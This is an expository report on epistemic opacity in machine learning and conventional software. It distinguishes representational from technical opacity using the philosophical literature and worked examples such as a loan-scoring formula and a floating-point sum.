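# Representational and technical opacity in machine learning and conventional software

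## What does it mean to call a computer system opaque?

A computer system is opaque to a person who cannot know something about it that matters for judging its results. Opacity is as much a subject for the philosophy of science as for computer science, because scientists, doctors and courts now act on outputs they could not work out themselves. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* gives an example from particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register some 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. When one working group considered using machine learning for this sorting, some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because nobody would be able to reconstruct why the system had kept one collision and discarded another.

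People disagree about whether machine learning is a special case or whether ordinary software is just as opaque. Readers need some vocabulary to follow the dispute.

### From a line of code to the processor

An algorithm is a finite sequence of unambiguous steps that leads from an input to a result. Long division is an example. An algorithm is abstract, and a program is one way of writing it down so that a computer can carry it out. Two programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages and build it from different parts. The text they write is called source code. In this report, "conventional software" means programs whose rules people wrote as source code.

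A script in the programming language Python might contain the line `average = total / count`, where the total is 7 and the count is 2. The processor, the chip that does the calculating, can execute only machine instructions, which are numeric codes for elementary operations such as fetching a number from memory or dividing one number by another, so it cannot execute this text. Python's interpreter, a program that reads scripts and carries them out, splits the line into its parts, looks up the values of `total` and `count`, runs its own division routine and stores the answer under the name `average`.

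The result of the Python line depends on the interpreter. Version 2 of Python gives 3, because it drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, while version 3 gives 3.5. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, points to this change to show that a script alone does not determine what the computer will do. The meaning of the interpreter's own code depends in turn on a compiler and the processor. The interpreter is written in C, and the compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions ahead of time, turned that C code into something the processor can execute.

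A program also relies on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and on the operating system, which loads programs into memory and divides the processor's time among them. Source code, libraries, compiler or interpreter, operating system and hardware together make up the computing stack. A computer simulation is a program that works out step by step how a mathematical model behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) advises readers to think of each simulation as a particular algorithm in a particular language, with a particular compiler, on a particular machine, because changing any of these can often change the results.

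### How a trained model differs

Suppose a bank wants a program to screen loan applications. In conventional software, a programmer might write a rule to reject anyone whose monthly instalment would exceed a third of their income. The programmer chose that limit, and anyone with the source code can find it.

In machine learning people write two other things, an architecture and a training program. The architecture is the general form of a calculation in which the numbers are still open. In a neural network, the most common kind of model in this debate, the form consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes

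a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the unit's inputs, and the w's and b are the open numbers, or weights. The function f is simple and fixed in advance; a common choice replaces any negative sum with zero. The result a is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer.

The training program fills in the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs past applications through the network, and expresses the distance between the network's outputs and what the borrowers really did as a single number, L. It then calculates, for every weight, how L would change if that weight rose a little, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

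w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many rounds the program stops. The architecture and the final weights together fix a function from inputs to outputs, and this function is the trained model. People chose the form of the calculation, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chose the individual weights, of which a large language model has billions.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) notes that machine learning has two stages, training and inference. Inference is the use of the finished model on a new input. The weights normally stay fixed during this stage, while the computer calculates new activations for each input. Creel concludes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and that someone may understand the first without understanding the second. *How Complexity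 Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished model's outputs, from "learning opacity", which concerns how training arrived at that model. It observes that designers with full access to the training process may still not understand how the network learns.

A trained model is still part of the computing stack. People wrote the source code for the training program. Inference is a long series of multiplications and additions that pass through libraries, compilers and a processor, just as the division of 7 by 2 did.

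### The claim and the reply

Many people claim that machine learning models are opaque because they are statistical, with rules that come from data rather than from a human author. *Public Constitutional AI* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's version of this claim. On the same view, conventional software is transparent even when it is complicated, because people wrote its rules and other people can read them.

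One view is that every layer of a computing system, from the source code to the processor, is partly opaque to the people who depend on it. Hinsen argues that conventional software can be just as opaque to its users as a machine learning model if its source code is the only documentation they have.

### Humphreys's definition

The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which predates the present debate. Humphreys was replying to two colleagues who had denied that simulation raised any new philosophical problems. He argued that simulation moves human beings out of the centre of science, because a computer now carries out steps that scientists used to check themselves. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically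 relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and the relevant elements are, roughly, those that bear on whether one is justified in accepting the result.

Humphreys had simulations in mind, whose rules people had mostly written by hand. His definition does not mention statistics or learning, nor does it require that the steps be vague or disorderly. A step can be definite and still be unknown to the person who relies on it. Greif remarks in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that one might naively expect computer models to be paradigms of transparency, since an algorithm by definition consists of unequivocal steps.

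A program is opaque to a particular person at a particular time, so calling it opaque is incomplete without saying to whom and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of how one's own computer works and how books are bound, which are opaque to many people at many times, though not to a technician or a bookbinder. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, describes an older case. During the French Revolution, a large staff of human calculators produced mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each needed to understand only their own step, which told them little about the whole, so the calculation was opaque to most of them. It was transparent to the mathematician in charge, who had planned it and could survey the entire process.

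Opacity can also disappear without any change to the system, because somebody reads the manual or takes a course. Two people with identical knowledge may still disagree about whether a system is opaque because they need different things from it. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader regards a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. Greif adds that in many cases no general standard exists for what is relevant. A rejected borrower may reasonably want to know which entry on the form led to the refusal, while an engineer at the bank may reasonably want to know how the program rounds.

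A fair comparison of how opaque two systems are should be made from the same person's point of view. Comparing a neural network as its builders see it with a payroll program as an office clerk sees it changes the person as well as the system.

A system can also very easily be opaque in the ordinary sense, because a person need only lack knowledge of one relevant element. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's complaint that calling a technology opaque in this sense tells us nothing distinctive about it. Essential opacity is supposed to be more informative. It depends on what kind of being the person is, so a system that is essentially opaque to one human being is essentially opaque to all, however well trained. Humphreys argues that simulations are essentially opaque because their computations are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans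 could in practice reproduce or understand them.

Creel objects to the part about speed, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch but can be examined afterwards. That seems right, and it means the argument has to depend on complexity. It is then less clear how strong the word "impossible" is meant to be, since more people, more time or better tools might overcome a limit "in practice". Greif reads it modestly, taking opacity to be essential to the extent that people have no realistic way to overcome their constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats essential opacity as different in kind from the everyday sort, while San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends the view that opacity comes in degrees. Degrees are probably more useful for comparing two sorts of system. If the standard is knowledge of every relevant step, few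 programs of any size would meet it, so it could not distinguish trained models from conventional software such as spreadsheets.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, points out that the usual accounts attribute opacity to some shortcoming of the people involved, such as missing skills, careless practice or the limits of human nature, and argues that this does not cover every case. This objection concerns the causes of opacity. Even if the cause sometimes lies in the system, we still have to say who is unable to know what.

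### Burrell's three forms

Humphreys's definition does not specify why a person lacks the knowledge. The best-known list of reasons is in Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which is about machine learning.

The first form in her list is secrecy, where a company or a public body withholds the workings of a system. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Next comes lack of technical training: the information is available, but the reader cannot make sense of it. The third form is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Each weight in a model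 counts as one dimension, and training adjusts all of them together to bring the error down. Nothing in that procedure, as described above, favours combinations of weights that correspond to reasons a person would give. (Whether this makes the statistics themselves the source of the trouble is a separate question.)

Secrecy and lack of training can make any software opaque. Hinsen reports that the terms of some scientific programs let users look at the source code but forbid them to compile it, or forbid them to publish reviews. He names Gaussian, a widely used chemistry package, as an example of such legal constraints. He also describes researchers who run statistical tests at the click of a button without knowing what they would have to learn to use them properly. Disclosure would solve the first problem and training the second, whether the software's rules came from a programmer or from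 data.

These forms of opacity still matter. The simplicity of the COMPAS program does not help a defendant whose score nobody will explain. But because these forms occur in both machine learning and conventional software, they cannot show whether machine learning is opaque in a way that conventional software is not. Creel sets them aside for a similar reason and studies only the opacity that affects skilled and knowledgeable creators and users. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses "shallow opacity" for opacity that affects only users and the people whose data a system processes, and "standard opacity" for opacity that also affects experts, including opacity about things they could find out through research.

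The line between opacity caused by a lack of training and opacity that no training could remove can be hard to draw. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that not all practical limits on human understanding are a matter of "illiteracy", and Hinsen thinks that scientists now use software whose precise function they could not understand even if they spent the rest of their careers studying it.

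An expert who has the source code, the weights and permission to run and inspect everything may still be unable to find out which operations a system carried out. This is technical opacity. The expert may also know every operation but be unable to say what the quantities inside the system stand for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later called this condition "representational opacity" when he turned to deep neural networks.

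## How does representational opacity differ from technical opacity?

In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Rafael Alvarado (not the Ramón Alvarado mentioned earlier) and Humphreys (2017) developed three concepts to describe the economic and cultural order that had grown up around very large data sets. One was representational opacity. The other two, according to the abstract that The Living Library reprints, were the "datasphere" and "thick mediation". They were concerned that automated methods may represent the world in ways people have no words for. Emanuele Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* quotes their remark that such representations have features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and their question about whether some of them might be permanently unknowable.

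Humphreys developed the idea further in a 2020 chapter on automated science and again in 2021. Bertolaso and Sterpetti, in *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, explain that he did so by analogy with his earlier concept of epistemic opacity. He argued that people design a neural network's hardware, software and architecture, but the computer constructs the details of its internal representations. These may refer to aspects of reality that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. He also drew a parallel with scientific realism, the debate over whether successful theories describe things that really exist. The parallel is presumably that a network, like a theory, can predict well even if it is unclear whether its inner parts correspond to anything.

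### Implicit and distributed representations

Humphreys called the representations in deep neural networks implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if a person has to carry out an inference or transformation to find out what it refers to. For example, a record of someone's date of birth implicitly represents their age, which can be calculated by subtraction. An implicit representation is therefore not necessarily opaque. According to Humphreys, the difficulty with deep networks is that often nobody knows which inference to make.

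In a distributed representation, many parts of a system together represent one thing, and each part also helps represent other things. In a local representation, by contrast, most elements of a model each stand for one element of what the model describes. In the usual equation for a falling ball, one symbol stands for height and another for time. Ratti observes that scientific models are often local in this way, but there are exceptions. A noise term may stand for nothing specific, and a model may assume an infinite population although none exists.

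He uses an example from psychiatry to show what changes with machine learning. A psychiatrist who helps prepare brain scans for a learning program can pick out features that matter in the field, such as the thickness of the cortex, and measure them in each image. With convolution, the system constructs its own features. The computer passes a small grid of weights over the image and calculates a weighted sum of the pixels in each region. Every step is definite, but the resulting numbers may measure something with no clear meaning to a psychiatrist.

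Humphreys used "representational opacity" for more than this. By Ratti's account the term also covered ignorance of how a network constructs its model, including the details of how training updates the weights. For a comparison with conventional software, which nobody trains, it is more useful to keep the term for ignorance of what the internal states stand for. (Ratti accepts that such opacity exists but argues that it hinders only some of the goals scientists have.)

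### The unsettled meaning of "technical opacity"

The term "technical opacity" has no comparable history, and writers use it to suit their purposes. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) apply it to trained models because optimisation often produces complicated, non-intuitive mathematical relationships between inputs and outputs. They contrast it with deliberate opacity, which is secrecy that an organisation chooses.

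Here, unlike in their usage, technical opacity means only a person's inability to find out the operations, at whatever layer they occur. Their usage would not help because it assumes a link between technical opacity and training, so a payroll program would hardly ever qualify, however little anyone could discover about its operations. It also counts a model as technically opaque when an engineer can list every multiplication in it but finds the overall pattern baffling.

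Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes something close to this, which he calls "Humphreys opacity". It is the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in time for the person who has to decide. The time limit matters because taking a year to examine a calculation does not help a doctor who must choose a treatment today.

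The distinction between "technical" and "representational" opacity is a working one and does not appear to be established in the literature. Two small programs illustrate it.

### A score with every step in view

Suppose a lender's program computes a score from an applicant's income and debt:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

A programmer rewrites it so that it first stores two intermediate quantities:

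u = income + debt

v = income − debt

score = −0.5u + 2.5v

For an applicant with income 4 and debt 1, the original gives 8 − 3 = 5. In the new version, u is 5 and v is 3, so the score is −2.5 + 7.5 = 5. Substituting the definitions of u and v into the last line shows that the two versions agree for every applicant.

Suppose the programmer also removes the labels and calls the inputs a and b. Readers can still follow every addition and multiplication, but they cannot tell that a is an income or what u and v represent, because the same arithmetic could apply to rainfall and evaporation.

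Restoring the names of the inputs only partly helps. A reader then learns that u is the sum of income and debt, a quantity that no loan officer uses. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 and an applicant with income 1 and debt 4 both have a u of 5, although the first scores 5 and the second scores −10.

This is a very small case of an implicit and distributed representation. The applicant's income and debt are each spread over u and v, so they have to be calculated, income as (u + v)/2 and debt as (u − v)/2. The example lacks the feature that worried Humphreys, since simple algebra is enough to recover both values.

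There was nothing special about the choice of u and v. Write x for the list of inputs and w for the list of multipliers, so that the score is w·x. If M is any invertible matrix, which is to say any way of mixing the inputs that can be undone, then

w·x = (wM⁻¹)·(Mx)

The program can store the mixed quantities Mx and apply the adjusted multipliers wM⁻¹ without changing the score. There are infinitely many such versions, and in exact arithmetic no test of inputs against outputs can reveal which one a program contains. Knowing perfectly how a system behaves is therefore not enough to determine what its internal states represent.

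Nobody fitted the score program to data, so representational opacity does not require statistics. Large neural networks may still be harder to read than this program, which has only two quantities to untangle and an obvious way to untangle them.

### A total with an uncertain value

The second program adds three numbers and stores the result under the name `total`. Say that the numbers are the shares of a borrower's income that go to three loans: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Everyone involved knows what `total` stands for. Its value nevertheless depends on how the computer groups the additions. In the most common standard format for numbers with a fractional part, known as double-precision floating point,

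(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The format stores each number in a limited number of binary digits. In binary, 0.1 never terminates, just as one third never terminates in decimal, so the computer stores a close approximation and rounds again after each addition. Grouping the additions differently changes the rounding. Here the totals differ in the sixteenth decimal place, which usually doesn't matter. But a rule that rejects any borrower whose total exceeds 0.6 would reject this borrower under the first grouping and accept them under the second.

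Users may be unable to see how the computer grouped the numbers. A library that sums a long list may divide it among several processors and add the partial sums as they arrive, so the order can vary between runs. In that case, users lack information about how the computer did the addition, rather than about what the numbers mean.

Creel reports a related case from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran, and got different results. By comparing the results, they found coding errors, and to reach full agreement they also had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration. Cosmologists had been using both packages without knowing about the errors, even though they knew what the model's quantities meant.

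### Four combinations

Since either kind of opacity can occur without the other, there are four possibilities.

| | The person can say what the states stand for | The person cannot say what the states stand for |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can find out the operations** | The original score program, with small whole-number inputs and clear labels | The version with u and v, without labels |
| **The person cannot find out the operations** | A `total` from a closed library that hides the order of addition | A large neural network on a remote service that hides the order of addition |

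Small neural networks can also fit in the top right cell. Creel points out that someone with the input and the current weights could trace each neuron's response through the layers and so predict how the network will classify an image. That person would still not know why the classification succeeds or how much each neuron contributed to it.

The bottom right cell contains both problems. Each activation in a large network is a rounded sum of many products, and a customer who uses the network over the internet may know neither the order of the additions nor what the activation represents. An engineer at the company that runs the service might be able to fix the order and record every operation, in which case the same network would belong in the cell above for that engineer.

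A program therefore has no fixed place in the table. Hinsen similarly treats transparency as a property of a computational task, not of a piece of software, because one program can contain both transparent and opaque functions. For example, a user might easily see how a spreadsheet adds a column of whole numbers but not how it fits a curve.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

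Creel argues that each can occur without the others. Functional transparency can be missing in genetic programming, a method in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best at a task, and recombines and alters them at random. People know the general class to which the final algorithm belongs, but the algorithm may be too long and unintuitive for them to understand. Structural transparency can be missing from ordinary code because programming languages hide detail on purpose. A scientist may call a ready-made Python function for integration and get a plausible number without realising that the function treats that type of data in an unexpected way. For run transparency, Creel describes cosmic rays that flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, an error that nobody could find by reading the program.

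Humphreys had hoped that breaking a process down into acceptable steps would also yield an understanding of the algorithm. Creel denies that it does. A person can always trace a program's execution line by line, but may still not understand how the steps interact to produce the result. She adds that tracing one path reveals little about the others, since it might be the path on which the program stops immediately with an error message. Technical transparency must therefore be defined for either a single run or everything the system might do.

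The unlabelled score program appears to have all three forms of transparency in her scheme. Its readers know the rule, 2a − 3b, and how the code implements it, and with small whole numbers they can easily work out what happens in any run. Yet they cannot say what any quantity in the program stands for.

Creel spreads questions of meaning across functional, structural and run transparency. She concludes that the trained network whose neurons an observer can trace lacks functional transparency, because we do not know how the learned algorithm brings about the classification. She also holds that structural transparency includes the best part of the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The quantity u would fail that requirement. Creel counts knowledge of how people collected the data as part of run transparency.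 Without that knowledge, one can easily mistake a count of arrests for a count of crimes. Some programs that estimate the risk of reoffending use the number of prior arrests, which is a biased measure of offending in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

Creel's three forms are better for locating a fault because they separate an error in the algorithm from one in the code or the machine, which technical opacity groups together. The distinction between representational and technical opacity is better for isolating the question of what states stand for, which can arise at any of Creel's levels.

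### Access, link and semantic opacity

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, treat that question as a separate category. They criticize earlier taxonomies, including Creel's, for concentrating on a system's inner structure and functioning and neglecting matters such as the format of the information it has learned. They distinguish access, link and semantic opacity.

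Access opacity is limited access to the elements that one needs to explain, predict or control a system's behaviour. To have access to an element is to know where it is and what role it plays in the whole. This kind of opacity can affect the training data, the procedures that do the training, or the finished model. For the procedures and the model, Facchini and Termine adopt a scale of five levels of description:

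1. the functions the system computes
2. the procedures for computing them
3. the algorithms
4. the program text
5. the physical execution

The two versions of the score program are the same at the first level but differ at lower levels. The problem with `total` appears only near the lowest level. Access opacity is therefore the closest counterpart of technical opacity, but it is broader because it also covers the training data and its causes include company secrecy and a reader's lack of skill.

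Semantic opacity is close to representational opacity. It occurs when people cannot give a meaning to the information a model has learned, which Facchini and Termine call content opacity, or to the inferences it performs, which they call inferential opacity. In the score program, a reader who did not know what u is would face content opacity. A reader who knew what u and v were but could make no sense of taking −0.5 of one and 2.5 of the other would face inferential opacity.

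They list three ways semantic opacity can arise: the model may have no well-defined interpretation, it may have one that a given person cannot understand, or it may have one that is unsuitable for the purpose. They think deep networks are prone to the first problem because the parameters take whichever values minimise the error, so those values have only an instrumental meaning. A system of written rules avoids this problem, they say, because one can map its symbols onto the things they name. That is true if somebody supplies the mapping, which nobody has done for the unlabelled score program.

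A system can have link opacity without being technically or representationally opaque. Link opacity occurs when scientists use a model to study a phenomenon and the model does not give them the information they need about causes, mechanisms or laws. Facchini and Termine imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, would be as opaque in this sense as a deep network, because neither would show the biologist the mechanism. The biologist could still follow every branch of the tree and say what each question was about, so the tree would be neither technically nor representationally opaque.

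The same paper reports that, contrary to the usual ranking, some researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models. These researchers want to learn about brains, and a network shows how an architecture somewhat like the brain could carry out the process. Explicit rules are less helpful for that purpose.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) uses "semantic opacity" for a difficulty with a model's outputs that need not involve its internal states. The difficulty arises when scientists can translate the outputs into scientific concepts only by relying on theoretical assumptions about the subject the model was supposed to help them understand. For example, a group of patients that an algorithm has sorted together might count as a disease only to someone who already has a theory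 of that disease.

There are other ways to divide opacity. Doboszewski and Elder mention Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it learns, and Søgaard's between the opacity of an inference and the opacity of training.

In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann and colleagues (2023) propose eight sources of opacity in three groups (architectural, analytical and socio-technical) and argue that the best way to make a system transparent depends on which source is at work. Opacity can also be classified by what people do not know, and the same gap in knowledge can have different causes. For example, people might not know what u means because the programmer never wrote it down, because the company keeps the documentation secret, or because a training procedure produced u and nobody ever assigned it a meaning. Each cause needs a different remedy, so someone who wants to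 repair a system needs to know which one is responsible. Someone comparing trained models with conventional software first needs to establish that people lack the same knowledge about both.

### Are the two kinds always separable?

Facchini and Termine regard their three forms of opacity as logically independent, meaning that none can be defined in terms of another and none is necessary or sufficient for another. But they add that one can cause another. Poor access to a learned model may leave a person unable to interpret it, because it is hard to say what a state stands for before finding it. In practice, one often has to answer the technical question first.

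Conversely, judging whether code is correct can depend on knowing what a variable is for. Suppose a reviewer of the lender's code comes across the line `u = income + debt`. It looks like a mistake, because people normally subtract debts from income. The reviewer knows exactly which operation the computer performs, but can't tell whether it is the right one without knowing what `u` is for.

The two kinds of opacity are also harder to distinguish at higher levels of description than when "operation" means an elementary step. An elementary step can be described without mentioning what its data represent, as in "add 1 to the number at this address." At a higher level, a programmer would describe the same event as counting one more missed payment, which specifies what the number means. Creel's functional transparency is knowledge at this higher level, which may be why her account of it involves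 questions of meaning.

It is harder to say what makes a state represent anything at all. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates a relational conception of representation from a functional one, and reserves the functional one for things such as activation patterns in neural networks and human brains. Roughly, a map represents a town because of a relation between the two, whereas a pattern of activity represents an edge in an image if the rest of the system uses it as a sign of an edge. If the functional view is right for neural networks, facts about operations largely determine what the states represent. Someone who knew every operation might then not know the meaning only because they had not yet worked out what follows from the operations. On the relational view, a complete record of the operations could still leave open what the states represent, as in the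 unlabelled score program, whose arithmetic suits loans and rainfall equally well.

Some states may also not represent anything. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks, built with few theoretical constraints, fall short of scientific representation. On substantive accounts of representation, scientists establish the relation between a model and its target by interpreting the model, and Kieval finds that people don't do this when they apply generic networks. His argument concerns whether such a network represents a phenomenon for science, so it does not rule out that single activations have a function inside the network. But it suggests a difference between technical and representational opacity. When a computer has run a program, there is a fact about which operations it carried out, even if nobody can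 recover it. There may be no such fact about what a given internal quantity represents, in which case better inspection tools would not supply one.

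## Is it the statistics that makes machine learning models opaque?

The score program shows that representational opacity can occur without statistics, but statistical methods might still explain why deep networks are so much harder to understand than a payroll program.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes one of the strongest statements of the claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that a video game character speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, because a human specifically programmed it to. But when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the general conditions, much as a gardener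 chooses a species and puts up a trellis, and the model's mechanisms emerge from them.

This argument depends on where the rules came from, not on probability. When a programmer adds a tipping button, at least one person knows what the new code is for, and later readers can try to recover that knowledge. But no one knew what most of the weights in a trained network were for when training set them.

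It is less clear that writing a system's rules is enough to understand it. Amodei's own examples of systems that we understand in principle but not in detail include cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each change according to a short rule about their neighbours. People write the rule, but the patterns it produces can be very hard to explain. Programs also do things that nobody intended, such as rejecting the borrower whose `total` came to 0.6000000000000001.

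### Five meanings of "statistical"

People who call machine learning opaque because it is statistical may be thinking of random outputs, rules estimated from data, a very large number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, such as weights), nonlinearity, or parameters that nobody assigned a meaning to.

Randomness is the easiest explanation to rule out. A language model calculates a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can set the software to always take the most probable one instead. The same prompt then produces the same answer, apart from small variations that the hardware can introduce, but the reasons for the answer are no clearer. Conversely, a ten-line program that shuffles a pack of cards gives unpredictable results, but anyone who reads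 code can understand it.

Rules estimated from data can also be easy to read. Suppose a bank wants to predict how many days late a borrower will pay, and a regression on its past records gives

days late = 12 + 4 × debt − 2 × income − 1 × years in current job

The method finds the four numbers that minimize the sum of the squared errors on past borrowers, so no person chose them. For a borrower with debt 3, income 4 and two years in the job, the prediction is 12 + 12 − 8 − 2 = 14 days. Anyone can see that the debt added 12 days and the income took off 8.

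Such an equation may be less informative than it looks. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs as this one does, are interpretable and deep networks are not. He separates three things that people might mean by transparency:

- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability).
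- Every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation (decomposability).
- People understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution (algorithmic transparency).

Linear models have a clear advantage over neural networks only in algorithmic transparency. A linear model with very many inputs may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. To match a deep network's accuracy, linear models also often need inputs so heavily processed that they no longer mean much to a reader.

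Even a coefficient with a familiar name can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age.

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| **Young** | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| **Everyone** | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

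In a hypothetical dataset, vaccinated people get flu at half the rate of unvaccinated people in each age group, but more often overall because most of them are old. A linear model of flu risk would give vaccination a positive coefficient if it left out age and a negative one if it included age. A reader who can follow every operation in the model without age may still misunderstand what its vaccination coefficient means. This is a mild form of representational opacity, and statistics contributes to it here because the meaning of a fitted coefficient depends on which other variables the model contains.

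Experiments suggest that people don't always benefit from seeing how a simple model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York City with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its inputs and predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's coefficients were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

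Andrew Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). In two public policy settings, they compared supposed black boxes with models usually considered interpretable, such as linear regression and shallow decision trees. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well people thought they understood the model. By these measures, the black boxes could be as easy to understand as the interpretable models.

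Both studies are several years old, and they are evidence about small models, not large language models, whose billions of weights nobody could usefully show to a participant. In the apartment study, the people who missed the model's mistakes were shown all of its operations, so technical opacity can't explain why they missed them.

### Søgaard's test

Size, nonlinearity and parameters without assigned meanings remain possible sources of opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines five properties that almost all such networks share. They are large and nonlinear. They are continuous, meaning that they calculate with values such as 0.37 and not only with discrete symbols. They are also what Søgaard calls instrumental, meaning that nobody has defined what their parameters mean. They are incremental, because training adjusts them a little at a time on small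 batches of examples in random order.

He asks which of these properties is sufficient for either of two kinds of opacity. A network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. To test a property, he adds it to a model that people already regard as transparent, such as a small decision tree, and sees whether the model becomes opaque.

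| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Yes | No |
| **Continuity** | No | No |
| **Nonlinearity** | No | No |
| **Instrumentality** | No | No |
| **Incrementality** | No | Yes, unless the algorithm is sure to reach the same result in any order |

A model's size produces inference-opacity because nobody can keep track of a decision tree with a million branches. It does not produce training-opacity. Søgaard's example is naive Bayes, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. However many parameters such a model has, each is a proportion that someone could work out by counting. If 120 of 200 defaulters had missed an earlier payment, the corresponding parameter is 0.6.

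Nonlinearity does not by itself make a model opaque. Søgaard describes a small decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. No weighted sum of colour and shape could separate the two classes with a single cut-off, but the tree's rule is easy to follow.

A small calculation shows why incremental training is different. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the training program moves the weight halfway towards each example in turn. If the examples are 1 and then 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and ends at 0.25. The same examples in the opposite order leave it at 0.5. Nobody could reconstruct the order from the final number alone. Real training programs process enormous numbers of examples in a random order that developers often do not record.

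Søgaard also argues that inference-opacity does not depend on training history. Training usually starts from random weights, so there is a tiny chance that one network's starting weights exactly match another's final weights. The two networks would then be equally hard to understand, even though only one had been trained.

If Søgaard is right, the main source of inference-opacity is unrelated to statistics, since a handwritten program can also have a million branches.

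Size alone may not make a program opaque. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, so no human could go through all its steps. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, nevertheless regard the program as transparent, because Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case the computer was considering and how it was checking it. If mathematicians trained a deep network to do the same job, they would not know how it was judging each case, even if it never made a mistake in testing.

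The proof is long, but a short description covers all of it. Similarly, a table of the squares of the first million numbers is very large but can be explained in one line. Size probably makes a system opaque only when nobody has a much shorter description that is still accurate. This fits Søgaard's comparison between explaining a network and summarising a book, where a shorter summary has to leave out more.

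Duede and Davey think that the training procedure is perfectly transparent and that only the trained network is opaque. They attribute the opacity to the network's high dimensionality, its nonlinearity and the partly random process that sets its weights. Søgaard accepts only high dimensionality as a source of inference-opacity. He argues that a single nonlinear step is easy to understand, and that a long sequence of them is hard to understand only because it is long.

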